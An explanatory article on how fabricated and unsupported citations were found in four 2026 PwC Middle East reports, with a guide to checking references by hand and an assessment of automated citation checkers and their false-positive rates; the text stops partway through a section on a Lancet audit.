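# How fabricated AI citations were traced in PwC's 2026 Middle East reports

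## What was found in the PwC reports, and who found it

In July 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero showed that four reports published by the consulting firm PwC Middle East cited works that do not exist and had footnotes leading to pages that do not support the text. GPTZero presented the evidence in *Chasing the Hallucinations*, which went online on 28 July according to IT之家's *报道称普华永道《转型治理》报告有 84% 概率完全由 AI 生成* (2026), a Chinese technology news story. The Financial Times verified the errors and published its own account, and other outlets were repeating it by 29 July.

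Most of the coverage used the word "hallucination", the usual term for false material that an AI system presents fluently and confidently. The word is too broad for references because it covers errors that need different checks. A fabricated citation is a reference to a work that does not exist, or one whose title, authors or publisher are invented or mixed from several works. An unsupported citation is a reference to a real source that does not contain what the report attributes to it.

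GPTZero found more unsupported citations than fabricated ones in the four reports, although the fabricated ones made the headlines. It counts only four citations as fabricated, using a strict definition to give authors the benefit of the doubt. These appear in three of the reports, which have about seventy references between them. The remaining report has none that meet the definition. GPTZero's article discusses 13 claims with unsupported citations and presents most of them as examples from a larger number.

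### Who did what

GPTZero runs an automated search for published reports with suspect references and examines them with its product Hallucination Check, a citation checker that looks up each reference in databases or on the web to see whether it exists. GPTZero's staff then analysed the PwC reports that the search had found, comparing their claims with the sources in the footnotes. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *GPTZero Flags Fabricated Citations in PwC Middle East Reports* names the researchers as Paul Esau, Om Ogale and Alex Cui.

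Before its PwC investigation, GPTZero had published similar findings about Deloitte, EY and KPMG, the other "Big Four" accounting and consulting firms. EY and KPMG withdrew reports after those investigations, according to International Accounting Bulletin.

The Financial Times provided the outside check and obtained a reply from PwC, which said it was updating "a limited number of supporting citations". Press accounts of the newspaper's story include material that GPTZero left out of its article. For example, Al Bayan's *هلاوس الذكاء الاصطناعي تضرب «بي دبليو سي»* (2026), an Arabic account from the United Arab Emirates, describes a footnote about an AI project at the bank JPMorgan that cited a teenage blogger with 280 followers.

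The story spread on 29 July through The Irish Times' *PwC published ‘thought leadership’ reports marred by AI hallucinations* (2026), The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026) and eWeek's *GPTZero Flags Suspected AI Content and False Citations in PwC Reports* (2026). The Next Web and eWeek credit the Financial Times with the verification, so the number of articles doesn't show how many people checked the footnotes.

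### PwC Middle East and the four reports

PwC (PricewaterhouseCoopers) is a network of legally separate firms with more than 370,000 people worldwide. PwC Middle East, the member firm for the region, describes itself in *Transforming governance* as having around 12,000 people in 30 offices across 12 countries.

All four reports are what consultancies call "thought leadership", papers that a firm gives away to display its expertise and attract clients. These four were meant to help PwC's partners win consulting work in the Middle East, according to International Accounting Bulletin. Al Bayan reports that the Big Four have published hundreds of such pieces about AI in the past few years, while urging their own staff to use AI to work faster. PwC also sells advice on using AI responsibly, which partly explains why the faulty footnotes became international news.

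GPTZero numbered the reports 1 to 4, and the numbers do not follow the order of publication.

Report 1, *Transforming Governance*, is a 16-page guide for governments on gathering and using feedback from citizens. It promotes a framework called Citizen Pulse. The copyright line gives the year, 2025, but no month.

Report 2 is PwC's *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape*, on electric and self-driving vehicles in the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), a group of six Arab Gulf states. It has country studies of Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and compares what robotaxis and ordinary taxis cost to run in Qatar. The copyright year is 2026, and the newest dated reference is from 26 November 2025. The download page, *Shaping GCC mobility landscape*, presents it as a joint report by PwC Middle East and Earthna, a policy research centre that Qatar Foundation set up. PwC also hosts a copy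 with a different reference list, so anyone repeating GPTZero's checks needs the same file GPTZero used.

In Report 3, *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem*, PwC warns that electric cars and their charging stations open new routes for cyberattacks, and advises groups ranging from governments and utilities to car owners. The file's web address places it in 2025, and its newest dated references are from 2024. On the report's web page, PwC states that the site contains some material made with the help of AI, under human review. This notice covers the whole website, so it doesn't establish whether anyone used AI for this report.

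Report 4, PwC's *Agentic AI*, is the oldest, dated by GPTZero to October 2024. Subtitled "an executive playbook", it makes the case to business leaders for AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through several steps with little human direction. It has also spread the most widely, with a Swiss edition and a Japanese translation, *エージェント型AI*. The translation repeats a survey figure whose citation in the original is unsupported.

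### GPTZero's interest in the finding

GPTZero sells the tools that produced the finding. Besides Hallucination Check, it offers an AI text detector, which estimates from wording alone whether a passage was machine-written. GPTZero's article on PwC is both research and advertising. It ends with an invitation to try Hallucination Check, shortly after a warning that people who rely only on human verification "are going to drown under the wave".

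GPTZero's investigations cannot support its claim that they have "proven the accuracy" of its tools. The researchers examined the PwC reports because an automated search had flagged them, and a list of successful hits does not show how many sound reports the software flagged by mistake or how many bad ones it missed. GPTZero also does not say how many reports the search covered, so the four cases are weak evidence of how common such errors are across PwC's publications.

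None of this makes the individual findings false. The reports are public, and a reader can check most of GPTZero's statements in a few minutes. GPTZero says that in report 3, reference 5 is missing and no footnote mark corresponds to reference 4. In the PDF on PwC's site, mark 4 follows the words "increasing global threat", and number 5 is a note at the foot of a page about fuel-cell vehicles. Unless PwC has altered the file since July, GPTZero misread it. The mistake is trivial and doesn't affect the findings about fabricated citations, but it is a reason to check GPTZero's list of errors before relying on it.

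GPTZero's text detector gave an 84% chance that *Transforming Governance* is entirely AI-generated. This is the most quoted number in the case, and IT之家 put it in its headline. The estimate is based on the report's prose style, so it would be the same even if every source were genuine.

### The address that "ended in chatgpt.com"

The description of a web address in one PwC footnote changed as the story was retold. The Next Web reported that the address "literally ended in" the name chatgpt.com, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East said it referenced ChatGPT "rather than a primary source". A reader of either version would conclude that PwC had cited a chatbot as its authority.

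In reference 4 of report 3, PwC cited a February 2021 news article about cyber threats to the energy sector from Energy Monitor, a website about the energy industry. The article's address is followed by a question mark and the text "utm_source=chatgpt.com&cf-view". The part before the "&" is a tracking parameter, text added to the end of a web address that shows the receiving site where a visitor came from. The link still goes to Energy Monitor, and the full address ends in "cf-view", not "chatgpt.com". The Next Web describes the tag correctly further down in its story.

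One number was also wrong. PwC's *Agentic AI* puts the share of Middle East chief executives who expect generative AI to change their business significantly at 73%, but Al Bayan and The Next Web both give 70%.

### The parts of a citation

The Energy Monitor reference is more complete than most in the four reports, and it has all the usual parts of a citation:

- the authors, N. Ferris and S. Van Renssen (PwC lists Ferris twice)
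- the date, 17 February 2021
- the title, "Cybersecurity threats escalate in the energy sector"
- the publisher, Energy Monitor
- the locator, here a web address, which tells the reader where to find the source

A citation of an academic paper gives the journal instead of the publisher, usually with a volume and page numbers. The locator is often a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code registered for one publication, which readers can look up online.

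This redundancy makes a citation checkable. A journal keeps a table of contents for each volume, authors keep lists of their publications, and a DOI should lead to the cited paper. These records match when the parts of a citation belong together, so a made-up part will usually conflict with at least one of them.

Consulting firms tend to shorten their references, which removes redundant details that would help identify the source. One entry in *Transforming Governance* consists of "World Bank (2023)" and a web address, with no title. Several entries in report 3 are only web addresses. GPTZero found that matching such entries to a real source can take "extensive detective work", and it could not reach a verdict on some of them.

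### How a language model comes to invent a reference

A language model, the software inside a chatbot, is trained on an enormous quantity of text. During training, the model predicts each next fragment of a passage, and an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the predictions. The result is a very detailed record of which words tend to follow which, without a separate entry for each paper.

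Suppose a user asks a language model without a search engine for a study of electric buses and air quality in some city. The model writes the reference as it writes any other sentence, by choosing a likely continuation at each step. It is likely to start with surnames common among researchers in that country, then add a recent year and a title on the pattern "The impact of X on Y in Z". The name of a real transport journal is likely to follow, then a volume, a page range and a DOI in that journal's format. Each choice is reasonable given the ones before it, but nothing checks the finished reference against a list of papers that exist.

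Whether a model cites a work correctly depends heavily on how often the work appears in its training text. A famous paper, cited thousands of times in nearly the same form, tends to come out right. An obscure one appears rarely or not at all, so the model fills the gaps with details from other works. GPTZero illustrates this with "Deep learning", a well-known article by Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, published in *Nature* in 2015. The hallucinated version lists the author as "Samuel LeCun Jackson", the journal as "Science & Nature" and the year as 2021. Digits are especially easy to get wrong, since a false page number reads as smoothly as a true one. Training can make these errors more likely when it rewards a confident answer over an admission that the model has none.

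A chatbot with web search instead sends a query to a search engine, which returns addresses and extracts, and sometimes the full text of the pages. The chatbot's software passes these to the model, which writes an answer and attaches links. Because the addresses come from an index of the web, the pages usually exist.

The model still writes the sentences itself, though, and they can misreport the pages. It may work from a short extract, pick up the wrong number, or attach a link to a claim that came from another page or from its training. In report 2, PwC puts China's charging network at "almost 13m" and cites the International Energy Agency, whose figure is 3.58 million public charging points. GPTZero suspects that an AI tool confused charging points with car sales while reading a chart. That is plausible, but PwC's previous sentence gives Chinese electric-car sales as nearly 13 million,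 and a hurried human could have carried the number over just as easily.

The same document can show signs of both processes. Report 3's reference list includes an apparently invented paper nine entries below the ChatGPT-tagged Energy Monitor link. Nobody outside PwC knows which tools the staff used for which lines, and Al Bayan points out that the firm did not explain how the errors got in.

Anyone checking references can catch an invented paper by searching for it. If a chatbot has misreported a real page, the search will find the page, and the checker will discover the error only by comparing the page with the claim.

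### Kinds of error in the four reports

The examples below all come from GPTZero's article.

| Kind of error | Example | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation, no such work | A paper on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh | 3 |
| Fabricated citation, real title with the wrong authors and date | An article on the crash of a self-driving car | 2 |
| Unsupported citation, source on another subject | A German bus association's statement, cited for "global megatrends" | 2 |
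| Unsupported citation, related source without the figure | Two sources on vehicle cybersecurity, cited for the worries of 60% of US electric-car owners | 3 |
| Homepage in place of a source | Australia's myGov site, cited for the use of Citizen Pulse | 1 |
| Title and link that do not match | "From Bots to Agents", with a link to a different article | 4 |
| Chatbot trace in a link | The tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" | 3 |
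| Typing error | "Hat percentage of car crashes", for "What percentage" | 2 |

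## Checking whether a cited source exists

GPTZero judged four references to be fabricated. Anyone can repeat its check by hand by comparing each part of a reference with outside records. The check does not show whether a real source supports the text that cites it.

### The steps of a manual check

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) manually checked suspicious references in computing-education papers for *Testing Our Foundations*. Several examples in these steps come from that study, which they wrote for a conference in February 2027.

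1. Separate the citation into authors, date, title, journal or publisher, and locator. Note which parts are missing, because each missing part means one test fewer.

2. Open the locator. For a DOI, enter the code at doi.org and compare the page that opens with the citation. Nature (2026) describes how the researcher Guillaume Cabanac came across a citation resembling a paper he had posted online in 2021. It gave the journal as *Nature*, where he had never published the paper, and the DOI did not lead to it. A correct DOI is not proof either. Denny and colleagues found a citation with the title, conference and DOI of a real paper on AI code generation, but with the names of three prominent scholars who did not write it.

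3. Search for the exact title in quotation marks, on the web and in a scholarly database such as Google Scholar. If nothing turns up, try a distinctive part of the title, since one mistyped word defeats an exact search. A hit counts only if it is the work itself. Searches also turn up documents that copied the citation and, since July 2026, articles about the PwC case.

4. Look in the named journal's volume and issue. Check that the volume belongs to the stated year and that an article starts on the stated page. Denny and colleagues had several reasons to reject one paper supposedly from a 2020 conference, among them that no article in the proceedings begins on page 36. A published volume has a fixed list of contents, so a paper's absence from it is much stronger evidence than an empty web search.

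5. Compare the authors with the title. In 2025 Deloitte gave the Australian government a report that credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor, with a book that does not exist. According to Fortune (2025), the researcher Christopher Rudge spotted the error because he had never heard of the book and its title was outside her field. The supposed author can also settle the question. One invented paper that Denny and colleagues found bears the name of Andrew Luxton-Reilly, a co-author of their study.

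6. Search for pages that have moved or disappeared. The Wayback Machine, a free service of the Internet Archive, keeps dated copies of web pages and lets anyone look them up by address. The publisher's own search box may find the page at a new address.

7. Give a verdict and state which parts failed. Denny and colleagues called a reference hallucinated only if repeated searches found no matching publication and some detail was demonstrably false. When the first reviewer found no credible record, a second one searched again. A merely incomplete reference did not count. If the searches fail but nothing in the citation is provably false, the fair verdict is "not found".

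Most suspicious references turn out not to be fabricated. Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references from papers published since 2021 and narrowed them to 464 suspicious ones, of which only 30 met their definition of fabrication. Thirteen of these were wholly invented, and 17 combined a real title with false details.

Many of the other suspect references were acceptable variants or contained ordinary human errors. Of 828 references that the researchers examined closely, 229 were correct in the PDF but garbled in the publisher's database, so it is safer to copy a reference from the document itself when checking it.

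### GPTZero's definition of a vibe citation

GPTZero uses its own term, "vibe citation", for a citation that probably came from generative AI. The definition has three groups of errors, which the company considers common in the output of language models and rare in human writing:

- titles, authors or locators that mix or paraphrase those of one or more real sources
- an invented author, title, web address, DOI, publisher, journal or conference
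- changes to the authors or title, such as a first name guessed from an initial, an added or missing author, or a longer or shorter title

Errors that a person could plausibly make, such as spelling mistakes, dead links and missing locators, do not count as signs of AI.

GPTZero classifies citations as real, flawed or hallucinated. Its example of a flawed citation to the article "Deep learning" misspells the title as "Deep leaning" and shortens Geoffrey Hinton's first name to "Geoff", but a reader could still find the article at once. In another example, for a report on the AI model Qwen2.5-Math, the flawed citation omits one author, while the hallucinated one gives a different title and names a different model, Qwen3.5.

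Flawed and hallucinated citations are harder to tell apart than the examples suggest. GPTZero lists a missing author as an AI error, but its own example of a merely flawed citation is also missing an author. People often leave authors out. Denny and colleagues found that omissions were by far the most common error in author lists, and they did not treat an omission as fabrication if the other details were right.

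GPTZero's definition also combines two questions, whether the details are false and whether AI produced them. Someone manually checking whether a source exists can answer only the first.

In its article on PwC, GPTZero gives the verdicts "fake" and "unsure". "Unsure" covers both a real paper cited with the wrong journal and web pages that only loosely match an entry. It is not one of the three classes.

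### The four fabricated citations

The clearest case is reference 14 in PwC's *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem*, which cites a paper on electric vehicles and air quality in Riyadh. The reference has every part an academic citation should have, so there are many details to check.

| Part | What PwC gives | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | S. A. Alotaibi, M. A. Alghamdi, A. H. Alzahrani | No such paper under these names |
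| Title | "The impact of electric vehicle adoption on urban air quality in Riyadh" | No trace |
| Journal | *Journal of Transport & Health* | A real journal |
| Year and volume | 2024, volume 24 | Volume 24 is from 2022 |
| Issue and pages | Issue 4, pages 151–162 | No matching article in the volume |
| DOI | 10.1016/j.jth.2024.10015 | Right pattern, but one digit short |

GPTZero based its verdict on two findings: it found no trace of the article, and nothing in the journal's volume matched it. According to eWeek, the investigators also couldn't find the article under the listed authors.

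The year and the DOI add to the evidence. By 2022 the journal had replaced page ranges with six-digit article numbers, which also form the last part of its DOIs. The citation has a page range, and its DOI ends in only five digits, although it begins convincingly with the code of the publisher, Elsevier, followed by the journal's abbreviation. A typing error could explain a missing digit or a wrong year, but not why the title, authors and volume also fail the check.

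PwC cites the paper and two other sources for a sentence about the cybersecurity of battery cooling systems. A study with that title would be an odd source for that sentence even if it were genuine.

The citation to "Christoph, M & Schober, H" in report 2 is a different kind of fabrication, because the article exists but PwC gives the wrong authors and the wrong year, 2018. PwC correctly places the article in *Applied Sciences*, volume 9, issue 23, article 5126, and its title, "Autonomous Driving. A Crash Explained in Detail", is correct except for the punctuation.

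In PwC's other copy of the report, the citation lists J. Betz and four colleagues as authors, gives the year as 2019 and adds the DOI, 10.3390/app9235126. That copy is undated, but it lacks several other references that GPTZero criticised, so it is probably a corrected version. If so, PwC has accepted GPTZero's verdict on this citation.

The error was easy to find. The DOI ends with an abbreviation of the journal's name followed by the volume, issue and article numbers, all of which were in the faulty citation. Anyone who knew this pattern could have built the DOI and seen the real authors' names within a minute.

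The two remaining cases are both in *Transforming Governance*, and the evidence for them is weaker. PwC cites a 2018 World Economic Forum publication called "The Fourth Industrial Revolution: Smart cities and AI applications" and links to the Forum's general reports page. GPTZero found several reports with similar titles but none with this one. The nearest match it lists is a Forum press release from September 2018 about cities and the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The year matches, so the citation may be a garbled reference to something real. It would still meet GPTZero's definition, which includes paraphrased titles.

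The other is an undated article, "Artificial intelligence in government services", which PwC attributes to the magazine *MIT Technology Review*. The link goes to the magazine's topic page on artificial intelligence. GPTZero found no article with that title. The "potential match" in its table cannot be the source PwC used, because the match's web address is dated 16 April 2026 and PwC's report has a 2025 copyright line. GPTZero does not discuss whether somebody meant to cite the topic page and made up a label for it.

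For both of these publications, a checker has to search a large website. Neither has a volume to look up, and an organisation can rename or remove a web page without leaving a record. The finding that no such title exists is therefore probably right, but less certain than it is for the Riyadh paper.

### A real paper in the wrong journal

In the entry after the Riyadh paper in report 3, PwC cites "Electric Vehicles Security and Privacy", by A. Brighente and five co-authors, as an article in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems*. The paper and the journal are both real, but the paper appeared in *ACM Transactions on Cyber-Physical Systems*.

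The DOI in the citation belongs to arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It identifies the paper but not the journal that later published it. Someone who had only the arXiv version could have made this mistake by guessing the journal instead of looking it up. A language model could have made it the same way.

GPTZero calls the citation a likely hallucination but marks it "unsure". Its written definition includes invented journals, so it seems to have chosen "unsure" because this journal exists, even though it is the wrong one. Under a stricter reading, the total would be five fabricated citations.

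Denny and colleagues would probably have missed an error like this, because when a reference matched a known title, they examined it by hand only if its authors looked wrong, and here the authors are right. They report false author names in all 17 of their citations with real titles, but this selection method made that result likely.

### The reference list of *Transforming Governance*

*Transforming Governance* lists 17 references. PwC numbered the first ten, and footnotes on pages 7 and 8 refer to them. The other seven have no numbers or footnotes, so a reader cannot tell which statements they support. GPTZero numbered these seven references 11 to 17 for its own table.

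| What the check finds | Entries | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Homepage of a government service, programme or agency | 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6 |
| Specific page or document | 3, 8, 10 | 3 |
| GPTZero's verdict "unsure" | 9, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16 | 6 |
| GPTZero's verdict "fake" | 11, 17 | 2 |

The pages are a press release from the software company Qualtrics, a United Nations survey of online government, and a page about an open data index.

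GPTZero counts seven unverifiable or loosely matching entries in its text, but only six have the verdict "unsure" in its table. The seventh may be one of the specific pages, or GPTZero may have miscounted. The company also counts 12 footnote marks in the report, while the PDF has 14, including a second 4 and a stray 8 in the middle of "Social Security Administration". Neither discrepancy changes a verdict.

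Both fabricated citations are in the unnumbered part of the list, so no particular statement in the report depends on them. Five of the six "unsure" entries are there too. All the numbered entries, and only those, have a colon after "Retrieved from", so somebody probably compiled the two parts separately.

Entries 13, 14 and 15 have different titles and web addresses, but GPTZero thinks they all refer to one PwC report from 2018. Their titles are "Customer experience is everything", "The future of customer experience: Consumer intelligence series" and "The future of customer experience: Australia report". PwC marks all three "n.d." (no date). Counting them as three sources makes the list look better researched than it is, but it does not mean any of them is fabricated.

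### Dead links and working links

These PwC entries also show why a dead link is poor evidence of fabrication. For entries 13 and 14, GPTZero's suggested matches are archived copies from the exact addresses PwC cites, one saved in March 2021 and the other in January 2025. The addresses were genuine, even if they no longer work. For entry 15, GPTZero found a page with the same file name in a different folder of PwC Australia's website. The World Bank page in entry 9 also seems to have moved to a longer address.

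A citation's link can fail because an organisation has rearranged its website, or because someone mistyped the address or copied only part of it. eWeek reported that some citations led to pages that "no longer existed or never existed", but only a page that never existed would suggest fabrication. An archived copy proves that a page once existed, but web archives do not save every page, so the lack of a copy proves little.

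A working link doesn't prove that a citation is sound either. The two fabricated citations in *Transforming Governance* have addresses for real sections of well-known websites, so a person or program that tested only whether the links open could pass both. Software that automates the whole check has the same weakness, along with other sources of error.

### Why short citations are hard to judge

Most entries in the four reports give far fewer details than the entry for the Riyadh paper. The 32 references in PwC's *Agentic AI* are little more than titles, and some are just the name of a product or website, such as "Insights Hub" or "AutoGen". The PDF includes links, but a reader with a printed copy has only the titles. *Shaping the GCC mobility landscape* usually gives a publisher, a title and a date, and sometimes less. One entry reads "Abu Dhabi Mobility. 'Autonomous Mobility'".

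A search for a general phrase such as "Autonomous Mobility" finds many pages, and readers may not be able to tell which one the writer used. If PwC had shortened the Riyadh citation to "Journal of Transport & Health (2024)", nobody could have shown that the paper did not exist, because the journal is real and published other papers that year.

A detailed citation is easier to prove fabricated than a vague one. GPTZero found no fabricated citations in *Agentic AI*, but that does not guarantee that all 32 references are sound. The missing details are not evidence of fabrication either, because consultants were shortening references long before chatbots existed, so counting the "unsure" entries as fake would be unjustified.

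### Four citations in about a hundred

The four citations that GPTZero judged to be fabricated are just under 4% of the roughly 104 source entries in the four reports.

Readers of the headlines would have expected more fabricated citations. The OECD's *PwC Middle East Reports Found Riddled with AI-Generated Misinformation* (2026) is an entry in an AI incident database. Its summary, labelled "AI generated", attributes fabricated citations to the four reports without mentioning that one has none. The headline of TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* continues with "in multiple reports", which is accurate but doesn't indicate how few citations were fabricated.

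In an earlier investigation, GPTZero judged 40 of 45 citation titles to be fake in an October 2025 KPMG report on customer experience, according to City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations*.

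## Using automated citation checkers

Conference organisers, researchers and companies such as GPTZero use citation checkers to look up far more references than people could by hand. The better programs find most fabricated citations, but many also flag a large share of sound ones, so a flag is only a reason to check the reference manually.

### How a checker works

Most checkers follow the same five steps.

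1. Extract the references. The program finds the reference list and cuts it into separate entries. This is difficult with a PDF, which records where characters sit on the page but often not where one reference ends and the next begins. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, report that GROBID, a common extraction program, sometimes recovered only about 10 references from a paper with 50 because it lost the later pages of the list.

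2. Split each entry into fields, such as authors, title, journal, year and DOI. Some checkers use fixed rules for this, and others use a language model.

3. Query databases. Common choices are Crossref, which holds the records that publishers file when they register DOIs, and two free indexes of research literature, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar.

4. Score the match. The program compares the citation with the closest records, field by field, and calculates how similar they are.

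5. Flag what is missing. If no record is similar enough, the program marks the reference as suspect.

The scoring rule largely determines which errors a checker catches. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, give the formula behind a free checker on the website AtomGPT. It rates the similarity of the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines the three ratings:

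score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". The year does not affect the score.

Assuming that the database returns the right papers, PwC's citation of the article on the crash of a self-driving car would score 60 + 0 + 15 = 75, or "partial", because it has the correct title and journal but the wrong authors. The citation of the paper on electric-vehicle security has the wrong journal but the correct title and authors, so it would score at least 85 and the checker would label it "verified".

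Neralla and colleagues tested the checker on 100 citations that GPTZero had confirmed as fabricated. It labelled 66 of them "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". False authors were the main sign of fabrication. Titles were a poor guide, with an average similarity of 62, because many fabricated citations borrow or imitate a real title. The test included no sound citations, so it does not measure how often the checker wrongly flags them.

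### Extraction errors that look like fabrication

In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) withdrew a finding from an earlier version of the study that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to nothing. The program used in the first audit had read the references from PDFs. When the space after a DOI was lost, it looked up the DOI with the next words attached and recorded the identifier as hallucinated. It also mistook fragments of tables for references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers.

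For the second audit, İlter read the reference lists from the authors' source files. Of the 939 citations labelled "phantoms" in the first audit, 652 matched the cited work automatically, and none turned out to be fabricated. The second audit found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first audit had extracted nothing.

Two of these fabricated citations each gave the correct arXiv number of a real paper but listed false authors and an altered title, so a checker that tested only the number would have accepted them.

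İlter also recommends separate labels for "not found" and "not checked". Databases sometimes block automated requests or fail to respond, and a checker that treats a failed search as proof that a reference doesn't exist will flag sound references.

### GPTZero's Hallucination Check

Hallucination Check searches the web as well as the usual databases. Shmatko and Esau describe the process for GPTZero in *How does GPTZero's Hallucination Check detector work*. The software first extracts the citations and sets aside those it cannot check, such as "Ibid." or private letters. It then searches GPTZero's own database, outside bibliographic databases and the web, and ranks the results by similarity.

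Next, the software compares the citation's title, authors, publisher or journal, date, web address and DOI with those of the best candidates. It compares meaning as well as spelling. For example, it should match the British and American titles of the first Harry Potter book, which differ by one word.

Fixed rules then classify the citation as "exist", "exist with minor issues", "fake", "unknown" or "unsure". The rules give the most weight to the authors and title, and label the citation "fake" if either clearly doesn't match.

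These rules partly conflict with GPTZero's article on PwC. The article's definition of a vibe citation excludes dead links, but the software classifies a citation as fake if it consists only of a broken web address. The software could therefore later classify the bare web addresses cited in PwC's *Building a cyber-resilient eMobility ecosystem* as "fake" if a publisher reorganises its website. The rules would also place the paper cited with the wrong journal in "exist with minor issues", whereas the article labels it "unsure".

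GPTZero claims in the article that it catches 99 out of 100 flawed citations. It admits that false positives are more common than misses, because the tool flags any citation it can't verify online. The article cites no test for this figure, and the technical documentation gives a lower one. In a test on 98 difficult citations, Hallucination Check found 94% of the fakes, which works out at 49 of 52, and wrongly labelled two other citations as fake. It correctly classified only 5 of the 11 citations with minor issues.

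A second test used 419 valid citations from peer-reviewed papers. The software flagged two as fake, a false positive rate of 0.5%, and found only a partial match for another 26.

GPTZero ran both tests itself. It took the 98 difficult citations from its own earlier investigations, which had used the same software, so the sample may contain few fakes of the kinds the software tends to miss. The 0.5% rate comes from academic papers and may not hold for consulting reports. Shmatko and Esau warn that a scan provides evidence and is "not an oracle".

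### An independent test of five checkers

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (July 2026), Badalova and Mayr compared five other checkers on 104 references from three scholarly documents. They had checked the references by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic.

Recall is the share of problematic references that a checker flags, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. RefChecker flagged 32 of the 33 problematic references, a recall of 97%. It also flagged 36 sound references, so 32 of its 68 flags were correct, a precision of 47%. The percentages in the table are calculated from Badalova and Mayr's counts.

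| Checker | Problematic, flagged | Problematic, missed | Sound, accepted | Sound, flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 97% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 | 88% | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 | 73% | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 | 55% | 47% |

None of the five checkers did well on both measures. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problems. HalRef's precision was no better than the 32% a program would have scored by flagging all 104 references. HalRef's developer built it for papers formatted for one group of conferences, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

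The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from a single document. "Problematic" references include real papers with a wrong DOI or journal as well as fabricated ones. The results therefore give only a rough idea of how well each checker would find invented papers.

### What the error rates mean for 1,000 references

Almost a third of the references in Badalova and Mayr's test were problematic. Fabricated citations are much rarer in most documents, so a checker's flags are less likely to be correct there.

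Suppose that a checker with RefChecker's error rates examines 1,000 references, of which 1% are fabricated:

- Of the 10 fabricated references, it flags 97%, or about 10.
- Of the 990 sound references, it flags 36/71, or about 502.

Only about 10 of the 512 flags are correct, so precision has fallen from 47% to 2%, although the checker works as well as before.

Better recall would hardly help, because the checker already catches nearly all the fabricated references. The number of false alarms depends on the false positive rate, which is the share of sound references that the checker flags. At the 0.5% rate that GPTZero reports for academic papers, the checker would flag about five sound references and nine fabricated ones.

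On the roughly 104 source entries in the PwC reports, RefChecker's rates would produce about four correct flags and 51 false ones.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, reached a similar conclusion with a larger set of test references. Most of the fabricated references were created for the test. The tools they compared had false positive rates of 4% to 70%. They calculate that if 2% of references were fabricated, one in every six to ten flags from the best tools would be correct.

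Kim and colleagues let GPT-5.1, a language model that newer ones have since replaced, look up references in Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. The model caught 97% of the fabricated references but also flagged 48% of the sound ones, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it. Every database has gaps, so it is safer to flag a reference only when none of the databases has a record of it.

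Without database access, GPT-5.1 also made more errors on recent sources. It wrongly flagged 41% of sound references in the main test and 76% in a set of papers from 2024 and 2025, many of them too new to be in its training data.

The researchers got much better results by running a rule-based checker first and sending only the uncertain references to a language model. This combination detected up to 99% of the fabricated references, with a false positive rate of about 4%. They treat the result as an upper limit because they developed the rule-based checker alongside the test.

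### How conferences handle the flags

Conferences that use checkers rely on people to remove the false alarms. ICLR (2026), a machine-learning conference with 19,525 valid submissions that year, searched for each reference in several databases and on the web. The organisers found a "significant false positive rate". For instance, the checker flagged real papers in other languages when authors had translated the titles into English. At least three people reviewed each paper with flagged references. The organisers rejected papers with confirmed fabrications and let authors appeal.

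ACL, a leading conference on language technology, ran its check after accepting papers for 2026 and found that more than 100 of them cited works that do not exist. Human experts reviewed all the flagged citations before the organisers rejected the papers.

GPTZero checked the 2025 papers from NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, after publication. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 papers and listed 100 confirmed hallucinations in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They give the number of affected papers as both 51 and 53. One citation names its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith".

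Unlike the findings above, the results from Sakai and colleagues show how many flagged papers people had to reject. Their program checked 17,842 papers from ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found suspect citations in 2,950. The researchers then checked by hand and confirmed at least one fabricated citation in 295 of those papers, so nine out of ten flagged papers were false alarms. The confirmed cases rose from 20 papers in 2024 to 275 in 2025.

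Only 5% of papers with one flagged citation had a confirmed fabrication, compared with 77% of those with four or more. Someone with limited time should therefore start with documents that have several flags.

### Two large audits

Two research teams have used automated checks to estimate how common fabricated citations are in scientific papers. The audits each covered about 2.5 million papers but used different methods and produced very different totals.

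#### The *Lancet* audit

In *Fabricated citations*, a 2026 letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two other researchers examined biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026 in PubMed Central, a free archive. Of the 125.6 million references, they kept only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, a number that the PubMed database assigns to each article it lists.

For each reference, the program retrieved the record for its identifier and compared it with the citation. Automatic filters and a language model then excluded mismatches caused by formatting problems or ordinary mistakes. The program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classified a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

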